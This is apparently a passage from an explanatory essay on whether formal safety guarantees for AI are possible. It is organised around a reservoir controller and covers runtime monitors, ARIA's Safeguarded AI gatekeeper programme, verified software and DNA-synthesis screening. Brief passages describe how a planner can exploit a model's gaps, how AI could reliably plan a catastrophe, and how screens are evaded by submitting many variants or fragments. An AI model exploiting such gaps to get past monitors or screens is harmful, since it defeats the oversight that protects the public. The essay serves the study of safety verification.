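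Once engineers know about the dam, they can write down its limits and prove that releasing water whenever the level is above 8.0 m is safe within them. A second search relaxes each limit in turn and finds that a 14-hour gap between surges leads to a flood. Lowering the threshold to 7.9 m prevents a flood after one such gap. The first surge then peaks at 9.9 m, the level falls to 8.5 m over 14 hours, and the second surge peaks at exactly 10.0 m. A second short gap in a row would still cause a flood.

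A monitor can check these limits during operation. It can calculate the inflow from the gauge and the gate setting, then time each surge and each gap. When it detects a 14-hour gap, the gate is already open, so the usual fallback has no further effect and the monitor must alert the dam's operators. If the next gap is also 14 hours, the operators have 17 hours from the start of the second surge to hold back the third.

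Ensemble disagreement could suggest where to search, since Singh found that it ranked errors well. The monitor should compare predictions with real readings, because an alarm that Singh tested using only the simulated rollout detected bad predictions about as well as chance. That alarm checked whether the robot's predicted joint positions matched its predicted joint speeds.

Engineers should repeat these checks after improving a model, because better forecasts don't guarantee a better policy. Singh made 18 copies of the walking robot's model and trained them briefly on new data. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed in a separate physics simulator.

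## Whether complex environments allow any guarantee

Engineers who know about the upstream dam can make the reservoir safe, because only one serious cause was missing from its original model. A hospital or a city has many more causes, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could guarantee the safety of an AI system that acts there. The sceptical argument goes like this:

1. To guarantee that a system is safe in the real world, engineers need a model that covers every effect relevant to safety.
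2. Complex environments have effects that nobody has modelled.
3. Nothing inside a model reveals what it omits.
4. Therefore, nobody can guarantee that a system is safe in a complex environment.

Sceptics can also point out that nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Formal verification can prove that a spacecraft's landing software is free of certain bugs, but not that the parachute will open.

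### What a model has to cover

The argument depends on what it means for a model to cover an effect. The model might represent the cause, as a reservoir model does if it includes the dam, or it might only allow for the result, as a reservoir model does if it permits enough inflow without specifying the source.

The argument that complex environments rule out any guarantee seems to work only if "cover" changes its meaning partway through. Covering an effect can mean representing its cause or only allowing for the result. A guarantee doesn't require a model that represents every cause. For example, the proof for releasing water above 8.0 m applies to any source of water that stays within the stated limits on surges. A guarantee does require a model that allows for every result, and Dalrymple and colleagues make this part of their definition of Guaranteed Safe AI. But causes that nobody has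 modelled don't rule this out, because their effects may still be within the model's limits.

Generous limits can be useful, as they are in bridge design, where engineers plan for loads heavier than any they expect instead of modelling every lorry and gust of wind. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theoretical understanding later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. But these measured failure rates don't prove that a bridge will stand. The design rules are also meant for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that followed every rule and collapsed anyway. A planner searching for the cheapest permitted design could find such a design by accident, through model exploitation.

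Examining a model can't show what it omits, and generous limits don't solve this problem. A limit of 1.0 m of inflow an hour covers the dam's normal releases but not its collapse, and nothing in the model shows whether a collapse is possible. That evidence has to come from outside the model, for example from a survey of the valley.

Physics can supply some of this evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are probably completely accurate in certain domains, so a proof based on them could be trustworthy there. But someone still has to find out the facts of the particular situation, such as how much water is upstream.

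The sceptical argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that every guarantee about the real world depends on at least one claim that nobody can prove inside the model. How much this matters depends on how well people can support the claim. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a flood this year is at most 0.1% if inflow stays within certain limits, and the engineers think there is a 2% chance that it won't. The total risk is then at most

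0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

Proving that a flood is impossible inside the limits would reduce this only to 2.0%, while a survey that halved the engineers' doubt about the limits would reduce it to 1.1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including such doubts in the model, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects how reliable the model is. This works for doubts that somebody can put a number on, but the 2% is a judgement, and engineers who have never heard of the dam might choose a figure that is far too low. Some sceptics would call the result an estimate rather than a guarantee, but it matters more that people who rely on the 2.1% know that nearly all of it is a judgement about the valley.

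### Planning a catastrophe and ruling one out

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many of the most worrying AI scenarios involve a system that very reliably carries out a complicated plan, which requires accurate predictions. They argue that if AI can become powerful enough to threaten humanity in this way, then people can also create sufficiently accurate world models.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because finding one plan that works takes less knowledge than ruling out all harm. Suppose there are 20 ways to flood the reservoir, such as a surge from the dam, a jammed gate or a landslide into the water, and a model has an independent 90% chance of describing each one correctly. The model is almost certain to be right about at least one, which is enough for somebody who wants to cause a flood. A verifier needs it to be right about all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰,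 or about 12%.

An attacker can also watch what happens and adjust the plan, or try again after a failure, whereas a proof has to be right before the system acts. The verifier also needs to know about side effects that the attacker doesn't need to consider.

The reply works better for harm that an AI system intends. If the system can predict that its plan will flood a town, an equally capable predictor could too, and people could use that predictor to check the plan. They would still need to get the predictor to report what it predicts, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor would not help with harm that neither system predicts, such as the flood that the reservoir's original controller caused without planning to.

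A sufficiently accurate model might still be useless for a proof if people can't interpret it well enough to check its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas.

Proponents of formal guarantees argue that if nobody can model an environment well enough to ensure some property, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects formal guarantees but expects certainty from testing. But it doesn't show that a guarantee is possible. People can also make harm less likely without predicting much. For instance, keeping a reservoir nearly empty protects the town downstream from many kinds of surge, including some that no engineer has thought of.

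#### Whether AI can write the missing models

Models of the human body are still far from complete after decades of expert work. Sceptics therefore doubt that AI systems with human-level skills would fill the gaps soon, and relying on superhuman systems might mean waiting until the danger had already arrived. Defenders reply that AI can already speed up much of the work, such as turning scientific papers into formal models and searching for cases that a specification handles badly.

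AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but a proof can be complete even when the world model omits a cause. ARIA's May 2026 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme says that as AI scales up verification, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. People need to examine these with particular care. An AI system could well help by asking what lies upstream of a reservoir, but someone or something then has to find the answer.

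### Software

The sceptical argument is weaker the more of an environment people have written down. Software is the most favourable case, because people wrote most of the things a program interacts with. For translating a program from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that consists only of the inputs the program may receive and a threat model, which states what an attacker can and can't do. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to have none of the listed kinds of security flaw.

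The US defence research agency DARPA used proofs of this kind in its HACMS programme to build formally verified software for vehicles. ARIA reports that the verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by skilled testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

The main obstacle to proving properties of programs has been the labour, which grew quickly with the size of the program. ARIA expects AI tools to reduce this labour. Even then, each proof will cover only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that its answers are correct.

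Even a model of software can miss causes of its behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so many times that bits flip in neighboring rows. A proof about the program normally assumes that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them, so, like the proof about the reservoir, it can be correct and still not cover these bit flips.

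What has to be modeled also depends on what the proof is meant to show. A proof that nobody can break into a program requires a model of that program and of the attacker's options. To prove that the program will never damage any other computer, one would have to model every computer it might contact, including bugs that nobody has discovered. People would want this much broader assurance about an AI agent with internet access, because its environment is open even though everything in it is software.

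### DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser builds a DNA molecule from a sequence that a user enters. This is useful for medicine, but a malicious user could try to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two very different guarantees. One is that the machines provably can't make certain pathogens, and the other is that an AI system verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit.

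A guarantee that a synthesis machine won't make certain pathogens needs very little biology. Experts supply a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers prove that the machine rejects any order containing one of them. The world model covers the screening program, the machine and the ways somebody might tamper with it. Alternatively, engineers could prove, without using any biology, that the machine makes only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved authority.

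Proofs like these don't show that every molecule the machine makes is harmless. A new pathogen might not be on the list, or somebody might order harmless-looking fragments and join them later. If the machine requires a signature, safety depends on the judgement of the people who sign. Buyers also need to know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

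Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless is much harder. In the most demanding version, a verifier would have to simulate years of the molecule's effects throughout a human body, which is far beyond current science. A screener might avoid this by deliberately overestimating the danger. For example, it could reject any sequence that encodes a protein capable of helping a virus enter a human cell. It would then have to model only the contact between each protein and a small patch of the cell's surface.

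This would simplify screening, but it would reject some useful gene therapies, which also need to enter cells. It would also cover only one route to harm. A sequence could instead encode a toxin, attack crops or enter cells with the help of a gene-editing tool. The screener's designers could add a test for each route they thought of, but they would need to know that their list was complete.

A small failure rate isn't reassuring here either. If every variant of a dangerous sequence had an independent 1% chance of passing the screen, a malicious user who submitted 300 variants would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A proof about a listed sequence avoids this problem because it covers every attempt to order that sequence.

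### Driving within a set area

A self-driving car has to operate among people, but the company that runs it can choose the streets, hours and weather in which it drives. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a guarantee based on them. The world model is a set of scenarios that include the car's components, other road users, the road layout and the weather. The specification is a rulebook in which some rules can take priority over others.

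Within the listed scenarios, the car has to follow the whole rulebook. If a monitor detects that conditions no longer match the scenarios, a backup system takes over. It follows a smaller set of core rules and has its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. The car therefore loses some of its guarantee outside the listed scenarios, but not necessarily all of it.

A system's specification can be manageable even if some of its components are hard to specify. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a cyclist, so nobody can prove that a cyclist detector is always correct. But engineers can specify how much space the car as a whole has to leave around a cyclist. To prove that the car leaves that space, they need an assumption about how badly the detector can fail, and they can test that assumption on the streets where the car will drive.

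Other people's behaviour is harder to deal with. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 m to stop even if it starts braking instantly. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 m ahead at any moment, nobody can prove that the car is safe at that speed. Engineers could plan for this worst case by making the car crawl everywhere. Otherwise, they have to assume that pedestrians won't do this, and the guarantee won't cover one who does.

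Road users can also change their behaviour after testing ends. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change would be weaker evidence that the next million will be safe.

Using several models in a single project creates another difficulty. Zou points out that the simulator, the planner, the runtime monitor and the safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) may be based on different interpretations of uncertainty or the operating limits. Suppose a car's safety case requires camera visibility of at least 100 m, but the monitor raises an alarm only when visibility falls below 60 m. At 80 m, the car is outside the conditions in its safety case, but the monitor doesn't alert the backup system. Engineers can find this kind of gap by comparing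 the documents, without discovering anything new about the world.

Zou adds that a safety case has to answer intervention queries, such as how safety would change if visibility got worse. If drivers in the training data slowed down in fog, the data would understate the danger to a car that didn't slow down.

For a limited area, a company could combine proofs about specific manoeuvres, statistical evidence from the same streets and a backup for unfamiliar conditions. This could justify a low estimated rate of injuries, but it wouldn't prove that the company's cars will never injure anyone. The company would also need new evidence for the estimate if it expanded to another city.

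### Epidemics, economies and the climate

The most ambitious application Dalrymple and colleagues propose is an AI system that designs ways to engineer the climate and verifies that they will stabilise it without harming ecosystems. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a guarantee. There is only one climate, so nobody can repeat the experiment, and the specification covers the health of every ecosystem the intervention might affect.

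Large systems also affect one another. ARIA's 2024 plan gives two examples: a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. A grid model that leaves out epidemics is therefore missing a cause, as is an epidemic model that leaves out vaccine research. Joining the models would help, but each new part would leave things out too.

Size can sometimes make prediction easier. The total electricity use of a million households is much steadier than that of one household. If each household's use varied independently, with a standard deviation as large as its average, the total would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1% of its average. In a heatwave, however, people turn on their air conditioning at the same time, so the independence assumption fails when the grid is under the most strain.

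In practice, people rely on more limited checks. They can verify that a program solves the intended equations, and that water, energy or people don't appear from nowhere. They can compare a model's results with historical data, or run several models and report the range of results. Weather forecasters can score their forecasts every day. None of these checks establishes an upper limit on the probability that an untried policy will cause serious harm. For economic policy, the Lucas critique is that a good historical fit may not last under a new policy, because people may change their behavior in response.

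In its 2026 plan, ARIA aims to make scientific models in fields such as epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics more formal and easier to audit, but not to certify autonomous systems that rely on them. ARIA suggests that verification in these fields may need to check for consistency instead of correctness, because the causes are uncertain.

For example, an epidemic model might show 1,000 people leaving the infected group in a week but only 900 joining the recovered and dead groups. A program could find this contradiction without any information about the real epidemic. Finding it would be useful, particularly in a large model with many authors. But a consistent model can still be wrong, like the reservoir model, which had no contradictions even though it left out the dam.

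### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to show that quantitative guarantees were feasible for advanced AI. David Dalrymple, the programme director, proposed a workflow called a gatekeeper in the 2024 plan. AI systems would help experts write a world model and a safety specification, and people would audit each change. Other AI systems would train a controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. A simple, verified program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

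One example specification required a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI system would harm anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This excludes harm that would have happened anyway, but it requires the model to predict two futures. At the reservoir, a verifier would need to predict what happens with the controller and what would have happened without it.

ARIA hoped to demonstrate the workflow in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials, where full adoption might be worth billions of pounds. Its much larger aim was for competing developers to agree to use the most advanced AI only with gatekeepers. ARIA thought they might agree if gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. The 5% figure came from a simplified model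 of the developers' incentives.

In late 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a single non-profit for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant.

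Version 2.0 of the plan followed in May 2026, under a new programme director, Nora Ammann. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It gave the speed of AI progress as one reason for the change. It also thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it chose to focus on making society more resilient.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA sees an urgent need, because AI is making attacks easier, and good prospects for progress. Dalrymple added in the 2025 interview that results come back faster in information technology than in other fields. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. At the reservoir, this could stop an attacker from sending the controller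 false gauge readings over the internet, but it would have no effect on the dam itself.

ARIA is now funding teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and requires them to state their threat models and assumptions clearly. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break each system. Combining proofs with attacks is sensible because an attacker may find threats that the threat model leaves out, which a proof can't reveal.

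ARIA's two reasons for changing its plan don't include a finding that complex environments are impossible to model, so the change doesn't settle the sceptical argument. But the programme is starting with the kind of environment in which that argument is weakest. ARIA still aims to work on energy, transport and medical devices later, and it expects to keep revising what it considers achievable as AI improves.

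Some of the funded work already deals with more open environments. ARIA describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. Interviews can reveal causes that are missing from the data. If the dam above the reservoir had been idle for years, the inflow records would contain no sign of it, but somebody who worked in the valley could have told the engineers about it.
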